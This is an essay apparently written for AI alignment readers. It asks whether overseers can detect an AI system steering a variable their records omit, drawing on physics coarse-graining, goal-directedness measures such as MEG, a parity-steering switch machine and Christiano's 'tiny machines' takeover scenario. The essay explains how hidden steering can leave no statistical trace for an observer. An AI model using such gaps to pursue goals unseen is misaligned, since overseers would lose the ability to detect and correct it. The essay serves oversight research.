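# AI systems that steer variables their overseers do not track

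## How a system can steer something its observer does not see

The people who run an AI system infer its goals mostly from records of what it does. A company might log the commands a coding agent runs, the files it changes and its test results. An engineer reading that log can see that the agent works towards passing tests, because it repairs the code whenever a test fails. But the engineer can see this only because the log includes test results. If the agent also acted to keep some other quantity at a particular level, and nobody logged that quantity, the engineer might see only ordinary, unrelated edits.

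A system's *overseer* is the person, team or automated monitor that judges what the system is doing. Whether anyone would notice the steering depends on what the overseer records. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from physicists, who have argued since the nineteenth century about how far their conclusions depend on what they choose to record.

### States, variables and descriptions

A *state* is a complete specification of a system at one moment. For a box of gas, it gives the position and velocity of every molecule. A *variable* is any quantity that has a definite value in each state, such as the temperature of the gas or the number of molecules in the left half of the box. A system has far more variables than anyone could write down. An overseer's *description* is the set of variables the overseer records about a system and its surroundings, together with how finely the overseer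 records each one.

Any practical description groups different states together. A thermometer that reads to the nearest degree gives the same number for a huge number of molecular arrangements. Physicists call this grouping *coarse-graining* and each group a *macrostate*. As Shalizi and Moore point out in *What Is a Macrostate?*, two sets of variables can divide the same states differently. One set may divide them more finely than the other, or the macrostates of one may partly overlap those of the other. For an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, pressure and volume define the same macrostates as temperature and entropy, so an overseer who logs pressure and volume can calculate the temperature from the log. An *untracked variable* is one that is neither in the description nor computable from it.

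*Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) concedes that physicists may choose different variables and scales of coarse-graining, and that the entropy they calculate will depend on the choice. *Why do we remember the past and not the future?* (2014) argues instead that the physical situation determines the relevant variables, which are the ones through which a system interacts with something outside it. Air behind a single piston has one entropy function, but the same air has another if it pushes on two pistons, one with a filter that lets oxygen through and one with a filter that lets nitrogen through. This points to a possible problem for oversight, since an AI system may act on its surroundings through variables that its overseer has no instruments to measure.

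*The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) argues that the entropy an experimenter calculates from a chosen set of variables obeys the second law of thermodynamics only while nobody manipulates a variable outside that set. If someone does so without the experimenter's knowledge, the experimenter may see entropy fall spontaneously, which would appear to violate the law. Jaynes imagined two kinds of argon, identical except that one dissolves in "Whifnium", an element nobody has yet discovered. Today's chemists, mixing two samples of argon, correctly find no change in entropy as defined by the variables they know, and they cannot control how much of each kind they have.

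The two argons are missing from those chemists' *ontology*, the basic kinds of things and quantities that a person or a model uses to represent the world. An overseer who has left out temperature can buy a thermometer, but nobody can look for an instrument to measure something they have never thought of.

Shalizi and Moore describe how observers can find variables they are missing. Observers start with the variables they can see and notice patterns over time that those variables do not explain. They then postulate further variables and build instruments to measure them, stopping when the variables' present values predict the future as well as the whole record does. This is a fair sketch of how a science grows, but it relies on the missing variable leaving some pattern among the recorded ones.

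### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

To say that a system steers a variable, we need an account of what steering looks like from outside. There is no accepted formal definition, according to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by researchers who study the foundations of agency. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives a much-discussed informal one. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations, the *target set*, from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and that keeps doing so even if perturbed along the way.

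Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly moves the guess down the slope of the function (x² − 2)², which is zero where x² equals 2. If someone stops the program halfway, changes the guess to 1.9 and lets it continue, it still arrives at 1.41421356. The target set here is that one number, and the basin is the range of guesses that lead to it. A negative guess lies outside the basin because it leads to the negative root. By contrast, if someone moves one of a set of billiard balls in motion, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, and nothing pulls them back to the original one. A ball in a valley is an intermediate case. It rolls back to the bottom if someone pushes it, but not if someone carves it into a cube.

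Each of these analyses begins with a choice of what counts as a configuration. For the program it is the value of the guess, for a growing tree it is the arrangement of atoms in a cube of space a hundred metres on a side, and for a capped bottle it is the positions of the water molecules. Readers questioned this choice in the comments under Flint's essay. One observed that you can always add dummy variables that the system resets to zero at every step. This makes the basin as large as you like without enlarging the target set, so an ordinary system counts as a powerful optimizer. Another critique, which Aryeh Englander posted on behalf of a colleague, concerned the bottle. Flint had denied that a capped bottle is an optimizing system, partly because the analysis counted only molecules already inside it as the basin. But if the cap lets molecules in and not out, molecules anywhere in the surrounding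 room eventually hit the cap and end up inside, so the basin could include those positions too. Whether this bottle is an optimizing system then depends on which starting positions the analyst includes, even though its behaviour is the same either way.

Flint partly answers this by insisting on physical configurations, down to the atoms. A description at that level leaves nothing out, and whether the atoms drift towards some small region of possible configurations is a fact about the world. But no overseer records atoms. An overseer has to apply the definition to the variables in the description, as with formal measures of goal-directedness, and has to recognise some set of end states as worth naming. *draft introduction to optimization*, an online essay that ranks states from worse to better instead of marking off a target set, reaches a similar conclusion, that how much optimization one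 finds depends on what one wants to measure against.

### Steering and side effects

Perturbations also help distinguish what a system steers from what it merely changes. *Steering* means bringing a variable to particular values and restoring them when something disturbs it. A *side effect* is a change the system causes but would not act to restore. A heater with a thermostat steers a room's temperature and, as a side effect, increases the electricity bill. If someone opens a window, the heater works harder to keep the room warm, but if the price of electricity halves, it does nothing to bring the bill back up. A *disturbance* is an outside change to a variable, made to test whether the system counteracts it, and the *target variable* is the one the system restores.

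People are surprisingly poor at telling by eye what someone is controlling from the side effects of controlling it. *Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) used an old classroom demonstration with a whiteboard and a rubber band knotted in the middle to make two loops. The demonstrator privately tells a volunteer to keep the knot over a dot on the board, and each of them puts a pen through one loop. As the demonstrator's pen wanders, the volunteer has to make equal and opposite movements to hold the knot still, and the volunteer's pen leaves a line that looks a little like two kangaroos boxing.

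The researchers showed a 32-second video of this to about a hundred visitors at university open days and asked what the volunteer had been told to do. Nobody answered correctly. They said the volunteer was drawing something, copying the other person, or doing the opposite. In an online version, which mentioned the knot in its instructions, 26 of 203 first-time viewers (13%) gave the right answer. Telling people to watch the knot hardly helped, as 5 of 40 then answered correctly, compared with 4 of 39 told to watch the pen.

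To check that the drawing was a side effect, Willett and colleagues built a computer model that only held the knot at a reference point. The model had no information about the shape its pen was tracing, yet its pen movements correlated with the volunteer's at 0.98. The model fit best when the reference point was slightly away from the dot, because the volunteer was looking at the board from an angle and had been holding the knot where it *looked* aligned. Even the people who had set the goal were therefore slightly wrong about which variable the volunteer was controlling.

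The knot was in plain view throughout, though, so these viewers could see the target variable and still drew the wrong conclusion. Better training might correct that failure of inference. The example of a small invented machine shows how much worse off an overseer is when its description omits the variable.

### The eight-switch machine

In a simple example, a machine acts on a row of eight switches. At the start of each round, a separate toss of a fair coin sets each switch on or off. The machine then counts how many are on. If the number is odd, it flips one switch at random. Otherwise it does nothing. At the end of the round, an observer takes a snapshot of the switches.

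Flipping one switch changes the number of switches that are on by one, so an odd count always becomes even. The row's parity (whether that count is odd or even) is therefore even in every snapshot. Without the machine, it would be even half the time, and the chance of ten even snapshots in a row would be 1 in 1,024, so anyone who checked parity would become suspicious within minutes.

Now let the observer's camera miss one switch, no matter which. There are 256 possible settings of the row, and half of them, 128, are even. An even setting can arise at the end of a round in two ways. The coins may produce it directly, with chance 1/256. Or they may produce one of the eight odd settings that differ from it by one switch, each with chance 1/256, after which the machine has a 1/8 chance of picking the switch that leads to it. The total is

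1/256 + 8 × (1/256 × 1/8) = 1/128.

So all 128 even settings are equally likely. Each pattern of the seven visible switches belongs to exactly one of them, because only one position of the hidden switch makes the whole row even. Each pattern therefore appears with probability 1/128, just as it would if the seven switches were independent fair coins. No statistic on those seven switches, over any number of rounds, can distinguish the snapshots from coin tosses.

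How much shows up depends on what the observer records and when:

| What the observer records | With the machine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All eight switches, end of round | Even number on, every time | Even number on, half the time |
| Any seven switches, end of round | Seven fair coins | Seven fair coins |
| Only whether exactly four of the eight are on, end of round | Yes in 55% of rounds | Yes in 27% of rounds |
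| Any seven switches, before and after the machine's turn | One of them flips in 7 rounds out of 16 | None ever flips |
| All eight switches, before and after the machine's turn | One flips whenever the count is odd | None ever flips |

The third row is a coarse-graining that reveals part of the machine's effect. Seventy settings have exactly four switches on, and all seventy are even, so the machine doubles their share from 70 in 256 to 70 in 128. An observer with that record would know that something was off but not what. The observer in the fourth row watches within a round and would certainly see the machine act, but with one switch hidden would not see what it was acting for. The flips would look like noise, because the seven visible switches give no clue to whether the full count is odd.

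The machine meets Flint's definition when described by all eight switches, but not when described by only seven. With eight, it goes from any of 256 settings to a target set of 128, and does so again after each random reset. With seven, it has no target set smaller than the basin. Half the basin is a large target, but ten such rows together would hold the whole array to one in 1,024 of its settings, and any seven switches from each row would still look like independent coin flips. An observer following the procedure that Shalizi and Moore describe would have no reason to look for an eighth switch, because the seven-switch snapshots contain no unexplained pattern over time.

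Parity is an extreme case, and other targets are harder to hide. *Bounded Independence vs. Moduli* (Boppana, Håstad and colleagues, 2016) studies rows of switches in which the number of switches turned on is always a multiple of some fixed number. With multiples of two, every set that leaves out just one switch can look perfectly random, however long the row is. With multiples of three, this is impossible for long rows. In a row of eighty, for example, some sets of 56 switches must depart from fair coins. But the paper also proves that, for any fixed multiple, a long enough row can be arranged so that every set up to a certain fraction of the row looks random, so an observer who sees few enough switches can miss any of these targets completely.

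### The question and four positions

An AI system might steer a variable that its overseer's description leaves out. This raises the questions of whether tests for goals would miss the steering, whether missing it would matter, and whether anyone could search for a target that nobody had thought to name. On one view, every test for goals is relative to the variables the tester has chosen, so a finding of "no goal" applies only to those variables. On another, hidden steering matters only through its effects on things people already understand, which overseers can watch directly. Some researchers look instead to the AI's own knowledge of what it is doing, which may include the missing variable but would have to be translated into human terms. Some expect capable minds that learn about the same world to settle on mostly the same variables, in which case few targets would fall outside the variables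 people already use.

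## Position one: every test for goals depends on the variables chosen

On the first view, an evaluator who tests an AI system for goals and finds none has learned only that the variables in the test show no evidence of a goal. The case for this view comes largely from researchers who tried to define agents and goals precisely enough to test for them. They found that they could not apply their definitions without first choosing a list of variables.

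### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the most general argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They define *agency* as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Adapting a definition from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), they say an agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer can check each of these four conditions only after making a choice that the system itself does not settle. They call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

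They illustrate the boundary with an example from Niels Bohr. A stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. Software has the same ambiguity. If a learning program processes its observations through a neural network, an observer could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. This choice changes quantities such as the program's best available *policy* (its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes).

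A formal test of whether a system is the source of its actions needs a causal model, and the result can change with the variables in that model. The answer seems clear without a formal test in simple cases, such as a bird flapping its wings or a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball.

Goals are harder still, because any system with outputs fits some goal. An observer can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of setting the room to 20°, and that a rock on a hillside has the goal of rolling down. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. The observer therefore needs some rule for which goals count as meaningful, such as a preference for simple ones. Whether a system adapts also depends on which changes count. A system with a fixed rule that assigns an action to each situation is adaptive if any change of output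 counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of a frame and no proof of their main claim, but their examples make it plausible that reasonable frames can lead to different conclusions about the same system. They call the choices arbitrary, though some frames may still be better than others. They suggest that observers might select frames by how well these predict or explain behaviour, and leave comparing such principles to later work. An overseer will often make the choice without noticing, because setting up a log already involves picking the variables.

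### Finding an agent by experiment

The point about causal models comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which gives an experimental procedure for deciding whether a system contains an agent. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

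In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time. An experimenter records the mouse's choice, its new position and whether it gets the cheese, then changes the rules that connect these variables and gives the mouse enough trials to learn the new ones. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse starts going left. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slips, it starts aiming away from the cheese. Because the mouse's choice changes when the consequences of that choice change, the procedure labels it a decision.

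To find out what the mouse's decision is for, the experimenter cuts causal links between variables. When the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so position was only a means. The experimenter recorded no effects of getting the cheese, so there is no link to cut there, and the mouse keeps responding to where the cheese is. The procedure therefore labels the cheese as what the mouse values. If the experimenter had also recorded the mouse's hunger, the cheese might have turned out to be a means as well.

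Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence and describe the labels as "frame-dependent". They illustrate it with three people who each model the making of a thermometer in a reasonable way. The first records the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct, and finds that a designer chose the blueprint to get correct readings. The second leaves out the blueprint and finds that somebody chose the thermometer to get correct readings. The third leaves out the readings and finds only that the designer chose the blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer.

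Leaving out the readings does limited harm here, because the thermometer lies on the causal path to them. If a model omits the real target but includes its direct causes, the procedure labels those causes as the target, so the evaluator still learns that the system is steering toward something. But the procedure is sure to find a decision only if the model includes the target or something on the path to it, and that variable matters enough to shape the system's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to change how the variable works, and the system must be able to respond to the change. An evaluator who has never thought of a variable cannot include it in the model or experiment on it.

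The requirement to respond also excludes many trained systems. A reinforcement learner whose training has finished generally keeps its old policy when the rules change, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process, not the finished policy, as the agent. A thermostat is also excluded, because it would not adjust if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. So a system can steer a temperature, in the sense of restoring it after a disturbance, without being an agent by this definition.

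### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. A system is *goal-directed* to the degree that we can predict its choices by supposing it pursues some goal.

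The calculation begins with a causal model, which combines a diagram of arrows running from causes to effects with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. In the paper's running example, cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right. The mouse sees which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. The model's three variables are the side the cheese is on, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese.

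The evaluator then picks a decision variable (the move) and a target variable (getting the cheese), and proposes a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each value of the target, in this case +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

Next the evaluator works out how a system with that utility function would behave. It might pursue the goal well or badly, so the method considers every level of average utility that some policy could achieve. For each level it takes the policy that achieves it while being otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy here measures how unpredictable the choices are, so this is the maximum-entropy policy.) For a single decision these policies have a simple form, in which the probability of each option is proportional to

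exp(β × expected utility of the option).

The number β is the *rationality parameter*. When β is zero, the system chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best option more reliably. A negative β describes a system that avoids the goal.

Finally, the evaluator asks how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's actual choices than random guessing does:

MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(d | x) − log(1/n) ) ].

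Here π′ ranges over the maximum-entropy policies for the proposed utility function, d is the choice the system makes, x is the information it has when choosing, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour.

If a mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy has β = log 2 and also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log-probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats (the nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit). A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

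MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function does not change the score, and that the score is zero when the system acts at random or cannot affect the outcome. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because the cheese's location predicts their behavior equally well.

Often an evaluator suspects that a system has a goal but doesn't know what it is. The paper's example is a content recommender that might be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. For such cases, a version of MEG takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. With a yes-or-no target such as getting the cheese, the evaluator need only consider whether the system likes it, dislikes it or is indifferent. For larger problems, a neural network represents the utility function, and an algorithm adjusts the network to predict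 the behaviour as well as possible. The evaluator doesn't have to say which values of the target variables the system prefers, but still has to specify the variables.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated four-by-ten grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on a cliff that runs along the top row, while a wind sometimes blows it one square towards the cliff. The agent gains 10 points a step at the goal, loses 10 on the cliff, and loses 1 on any other square. In one experiment they mixed random moves into an optimal policy. The score from the search over utility functions fell from 26.1 when a tenth of the moves were random to 2.9 when half were and 0.09 when nine tenths were.

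The other experiment has more bearing on missing targets. The researchers enlarged the goal region from one square to four and scored an optimal policy each time. Measured against the reward the environment actually gave, the score fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 18.9 with four, because more policies do well when the goal is easy and success is weaker evidence of trying. The search over utility functions gave 34.3 and 35.4. With the larger region, the policy consistently headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those predicted it much better. An evaluator who checked only the reward as written would have seen about half the evidence. (With one goal square the search scored lower than the true reward, which can happen because the algorithm may miss the best utility function and guarantees only a lower bound.)

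The search found a narrower goal than the one the researchers had written down, but the network could reward only states of the grid, so the search could not have found a goal about anything else. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, warning that MEG "may be misleadingly low" if a policy aims at a variable "that we do not think to measure". Recording a variable too coarsely can also change the score. They advise treating MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, and add that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

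### A mouse that follows an unrecorded scent

A variant of the mouse example, which is not in the paper, shows how low the score can go. In each trial, there is a scent on one side of the mouse, and the mouse always moves towards it. The evaluator does not know about the scent and records only where the cheese is, which way the mouse moves and whether it gets the cheese.

If the scent and the cheese are on the same side 80% of the time, the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its record is statistically identical to that of the imperfect cheese-seeker above, so it also scores 0.19. In general the score for cheese depends only on how often the two coincide:

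| Scent and cheese on the same side | MEG for cheese | MEG for the scent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 50% (unrelated) | 0 | 0.69 |

The mouse behaves the same way in every row and is as goal-directed as a mouse can be in this setting. When scent and cheese are unrelated, the mouse seems to the evaluator to move at random, just as an observer of seven switches saw only coin tosses, and more data would not help. Ten runs would favor a goal over pure chance by 1,024 to 1 if the evaluator tests for the scent, and by about 7 to 1 if the evaluator tests for cheese that coincides with the scent 80% of the time. If they coincide 50% of the time, testing for cheese would give no evidence of a goal.

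A score of 0.19 could mislead an evaluator more than a zero would. This mouse makes no mistakes, and it would walk away from the cheese every time if someone moved the scent. But an evaluator who saw the score could easily take the mouse for a rather clumsy animal that wants cheese, and predict that a more capable one would get more of it.

Recording the scent solves the problem only if the evaluator also lists the cheese's position as an input to the mouse's decision. If the scent is the only input and coincides with the cheese 80% of the time, following the scent is the best strategy for a mouse that wants cheese. Cheese then scores 0.69, the same as the scent, and MEG does not distinguish the two goals. When both positions are inputs, the scores return to 0.19 for cheese and 0.69 for the scent.

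An evaluator might be able to notice that a variable is missing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies the reverse situation, in which a robot has to infer what a person wants. In one scenario, a person pushes a robot arm to make it carry cups closer to the table, but the robot's model doesn't include distance from the table among the things people can care about. The robot estimates β along with the goal. If β is low for every goal in the model, meaning the person seems to be acting almost at random whichever goal they have, the robot concludes that its list of goals is incomplete.

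This works because the robot can assume that a person who pushes its arm wants something. An evaluator testing an AI system for goals cannot assume that, and a system without goals would also produce a low β. Bobu and colleagues also point out that a robot may explain a person's behaviour fairly well with the wrong goal and attribute the rest to slight noise. The evaluator of the scent-following mouse makes this mistake at 90%.

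### Why recording everything does not help

Recording more variables is a partial remedy. It would have exposed the scent, but it can also raise the scores of systems without interesting goals. The unknown-utility version of MEG takes the best score over all functions of the target variables, so adding a variable to the targets can only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

In the extreme case, the targets include the system's own actions and the situations in which it takes them. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation then gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does and nothing else. MacDermott and colleagues say this is why measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. An evaluator who tracked every variable would find that every such system had a goal, which would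 not help identify the ones that were trying to achieve something.

Even in a simple case, adding a variable can make a system appear to have a goal it lacks. A clockwork mouse with a jammed wheel, for example, always turns left. It scores zero for cheese, but if the evaluator adds the mouse's final position to the targets, it scores 0.69 for being on the left. The experimental procedure of Kenton and colleagues would avoid this mistake. If someone rearranged the floor so that turning left carried the mouse to the right, it would still turn left, and the experimenter would conclude that it was not aiming for anything. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under such changes might separate real goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work. They do prove a result about recorded variables between a system's decisions and its target, and this result helps with distant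 goals.

They also mention penalising complicated utility functions, so that a goal tailored to fit everything one system does counts for little. But how simple a goal looks depends on the variables used to describe it. A goal that is simple in a system's own ontology could look like an arbitrary list of exceptions in the overseer's, and the penalty would then hide the goals the overseer is most likely to have missed.

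### Whether goal-directedness is objective

If the result of a test for goals depends on the variables chosen, there may be no fact of the matter for the test to get right. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They apply this argument to MEG and similar behavioural measures, and make a related argument against reading goals from an AI model's internals.

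Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples do little to undermine MEG. In one, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. In another, a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. If nothing the mouse does affects its utility, MEG is zero for every possible behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. But zero is the right answer in both cases if it means that the behaviour provides no evidence.

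They also describe two mice in one grid, each watching the other. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese must work out whether the rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. MEG's causal models treat everything outside the system as a fixed, partly random environment, and game-theoretic models that allow for rivals quickly become too large to compute. This is a serious practical limit on testing AI agents that work in teams, but being hard to compute doesn't make a quantity subjective.

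Their argument from granularity is stronger. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want the cheese only if it can eat it right away. For any goal there is a more specific one that adds a condition, and if that condition held every time anyone watched, the behaviour fits both goals equally well. An evaluator can separate two such goals by experiment, for example by swapping the cheese for cream cheese, but only after thinking of the difference. This is a strong argument for the first position. It is weaker support for the claim that there is nothing objective to find, because whether the mouse would go for the cream cheese doesn't depend on whether anyone thought to test it.

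In *True Believers*, Dennett, whose idea MEG formalises, contrasts two views of belief. On one, having a belief is like being infected with a virus, an internal matter of fact. On the other, it is like having style or talent, a matter of interpretation. Dennett tried to avoid both extremes. His own position, quoted in the online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, is that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but one that an observer can discern only by adopting a certain strategy for predicting behaviour. McAllister's *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026) similarly describes patterns in general as objective features of the data that have no significance until an observer picks them out.

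The scent-following mouse fits this description. An evaluator who records the scent and the cheese will get 0.69 for the scent and 0.19 for the cheese, and so will anyone else who records the same variables in the same setting. The evaluator chooses which variables to test, but the mouse's behaviour determines the scores. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more observer-centred result about beliefs. It proves that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, but holds that the observer imposes this model from outside and that the model may be trivial. An interpretation that is always available gives an overseer very little information. The score of 0.69 for the scent is informative because most mice would not get it.

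Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if people state the assumptions behind them. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in multi-agent simulations, without defining the goals in advance. But whoever runs such a simulation also has to decide what to record and which patterns to look for.

Even a complete record would not remove that difficulty. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people will do from physics alone, without thinking of them as having beliefs or desires. He argues that the Martians would still be missing "something perfectly objective", the patterns in human behaviour that are visible only to someone who does think of people that way. Every human goal is in principle computable from the Martians' complete physical description, but they miss the goals because they never think to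 compute them.

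## Position two: hidden steering matters only through effects people understand

An evaluator who picks the wrong variables may miss a goal entirely, but the second view holds that this is often harmless. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, argued in 2021 that events beyond human understanding are a problem only if they have consequences that people do understand. He had first expected such events to be a severe problem, and he called his new view tentative. He credited the basic point to the many people who had raised it with him over the years.

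### Two models of the same world

Christiano's argument starts from two *world-models*. The human model has four parts: a set S of possible histories of the world, a probability distribution P over them, a set Ω of possible observations, such as videos, and a function O that gives the observation each history would produce. The AI's world-model is (S′, P′, Ω, O′). Both models predict the same videos, so they share Ω, but their histories may be made of different things. People think of a bag as holding a certain number of rigid objects. The AI might represent only small parts that drift in and out of larger wholes, and it might classify plants without a category for trees.

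If someone asks this AI how many trees are in the garden, it needs a map c from S′ to S, which translates a history in its own terms into one in human terms. It works out what is probably happening, applies c, and reads the answer off the result. In general, c discards detail. If the AI keeps track of bacteria and people have no such concept, c drops all information about which bacteria live where. When Alice falls ill, the human model contains only the facts that she is sick and that sickness occurs unpredictably. If people lacked even the concept of sickness, her coughing would be random noise in the model too.

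The map c keeps only the distinctions that people have concepts for. Overseers do not track whatever c discards, even if the AI answers every question truthfully (how to train a model to do that is a separate problem).

### The tiny machines

Christiano's test case, which he admits is unrealistic, is an AI whose plan involves building tiny machines that the human world-model cannot represent. When the early stages of the plan are translated through c, people appear to be in control of their situation. In the AI's own model, the machines could easily overpower everyone, and computers made out of them are steering the future. If people ask whether they are in control, the faithfully translated answer is yes. The answer may also be yes if they ask whether they are free to think things over as they would wish, even though the machines are determining their conclusions.

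He gives several reasons for thinking that this is probably all right. People have preferences about how they deliberate, and they hold those preferences in human terms. To spoil the deliberation, the machines must therefore have effects that human terms can express. The eight-switch machine shows the logic on a small scale. It leaves no trace in snapshots of seven switches, but then nothing that depends only on those seven has changed either. If someone wires a lamp to the row so that it lights whenever the number of switches on is even, the lamp will be lit after every round instead of about half of them. Somebody who has never heard of parity could notice that. (The lamp is an effect of the target variable. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem deals with the opposite case, in which the recorded variables lie on the way to the target.)

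People can't always see an effect that they could describe. For example, the machines might hack a camera so that it shows a cat in an empty room. People can understand the claim that the image is fake, but they can't tell from the video. Christiano treats corrupted observations as a separate and more serious problem, and he thought the remaining work was much more tractable once he could leave out alien concepts.

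People can also put off the hardest judgements. For now, they need an AI to keep them safe, protect their deliberation, preserve their options and eventually do as they wish. If the deliberation goes well, they will in time learn about the tiny machines and everything else in the AI's ontology, and can then judge whether they were really in control.

The remaining reason is that the AI might look only a few weeks ahead, while people would need decades to discover that they disliked the result. Christiano replies that an AI that causes trouble through the machines, or could prevent it, must be doing some kind of abstract reasoning about the machines' long-term consequences. People need a trustworthy version of that reasoning, which they can follow without any concept of the machines. If the computers built from the machines do the reasoning instead, the AI must either simulate them or have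 grounds for expecting their decisions to have a certain effect, and in both cases it has knowledge that someone could translate.

This last reason applies only to systems that plan. Training could give an AI habits that hold some untracked variable steady, as a thermostat does. The point about effects would still apply to such a system, but there would be no reasoning to translate.

### Staying competitive with the AI

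The argument depends on people being "otherwise competitive with our AI". An earlier essay, *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019), helps explain this condition. It supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of *flexible influence*, meaning money, security and other resources they can use later, once they know what they want. If such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest, people can form 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, and by symmetry expect to end up with 99% of the influence. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" an opponent's strategy by adopting it, which requires no spying.

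Under this assumption, people do not have to understand the tiny machines as long as an AI working for them can exploit or counter the machines as well as a hostile AI could. Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true to be useful, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The first, which he considers the most important, is that people might be able to build capable AI systems but not aligned ones. Two others bear directly on hidden steering. People need food, air and working ecosystems, so an AI that needs none of these can threaten people in ways that they cannot threaten it. And if an AI serves "whatever Paul wants", an attacker can change what Paul wants without killing him.

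In the comments, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, asked what would happen if people did not realise that a certain kind of resource was valuable. Christiano answered that someone who expects rivals to be gathering more useful resources would want their own AI to do the same. Wei Dai objected that a person playing chess against a superhuman program may know that it is getting the better position and still have no remedy except to hand every move to another program that plays simply to win.

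Christiano's scheme more or less accepts that remedy, since the aligned AI is supposed to search for strategies as well as an unaligned one would. But people would then be relying on an AI whose moves they cannot follow, so they need to know that it is aligned. If the only system that can understand the tiny machines is the one under suspicion, people are not competitive with it in the sense the argument requires. I would count this requirement as the second position's most demanding assumption.

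### Finding a bias in random-looking events

Christiano imagines tiny machines that slightly alter how human brains work, so that neural events people took to be random instead favour whatever will lead people to make more paperclips. He suggests that someone who didn't know how the machines did this could still look at a series of these events, see that they favour paperclips, and conclude that the deliberation had gone wrong.

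The series would not have to be very long. Suppose each event has two possible results, equally likely in an undisturbed brain, and the machines make the one that favours paperclips come up 51% of the time. Over n events, the share of favourable results has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). The excess of 0.01, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

z = 0.01 × 2√n = 0.02√n.

The usual 5% significance test requires z = 1.96, which gives n = (1.96/0.02)², or about 9,600 events. With that many events, the test detects the bias about half the time.

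An analyst who doesn't suspect paperclips in particular could list a million possible outcomes and test for a bias towards each. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the standard (Bonferroni) correction divides 5% by a million, which raises the required z-score to 5.45.

| Outcomes tested | z required | Events for a 50% chance of detection | Events for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
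| 1 | 1.96 | 9,600 | 32,000 |
| 1 million | 5.45 | 74,000 | 126,000 |
| 1 trillion | 7.53 | 142,000 | 211,000 |

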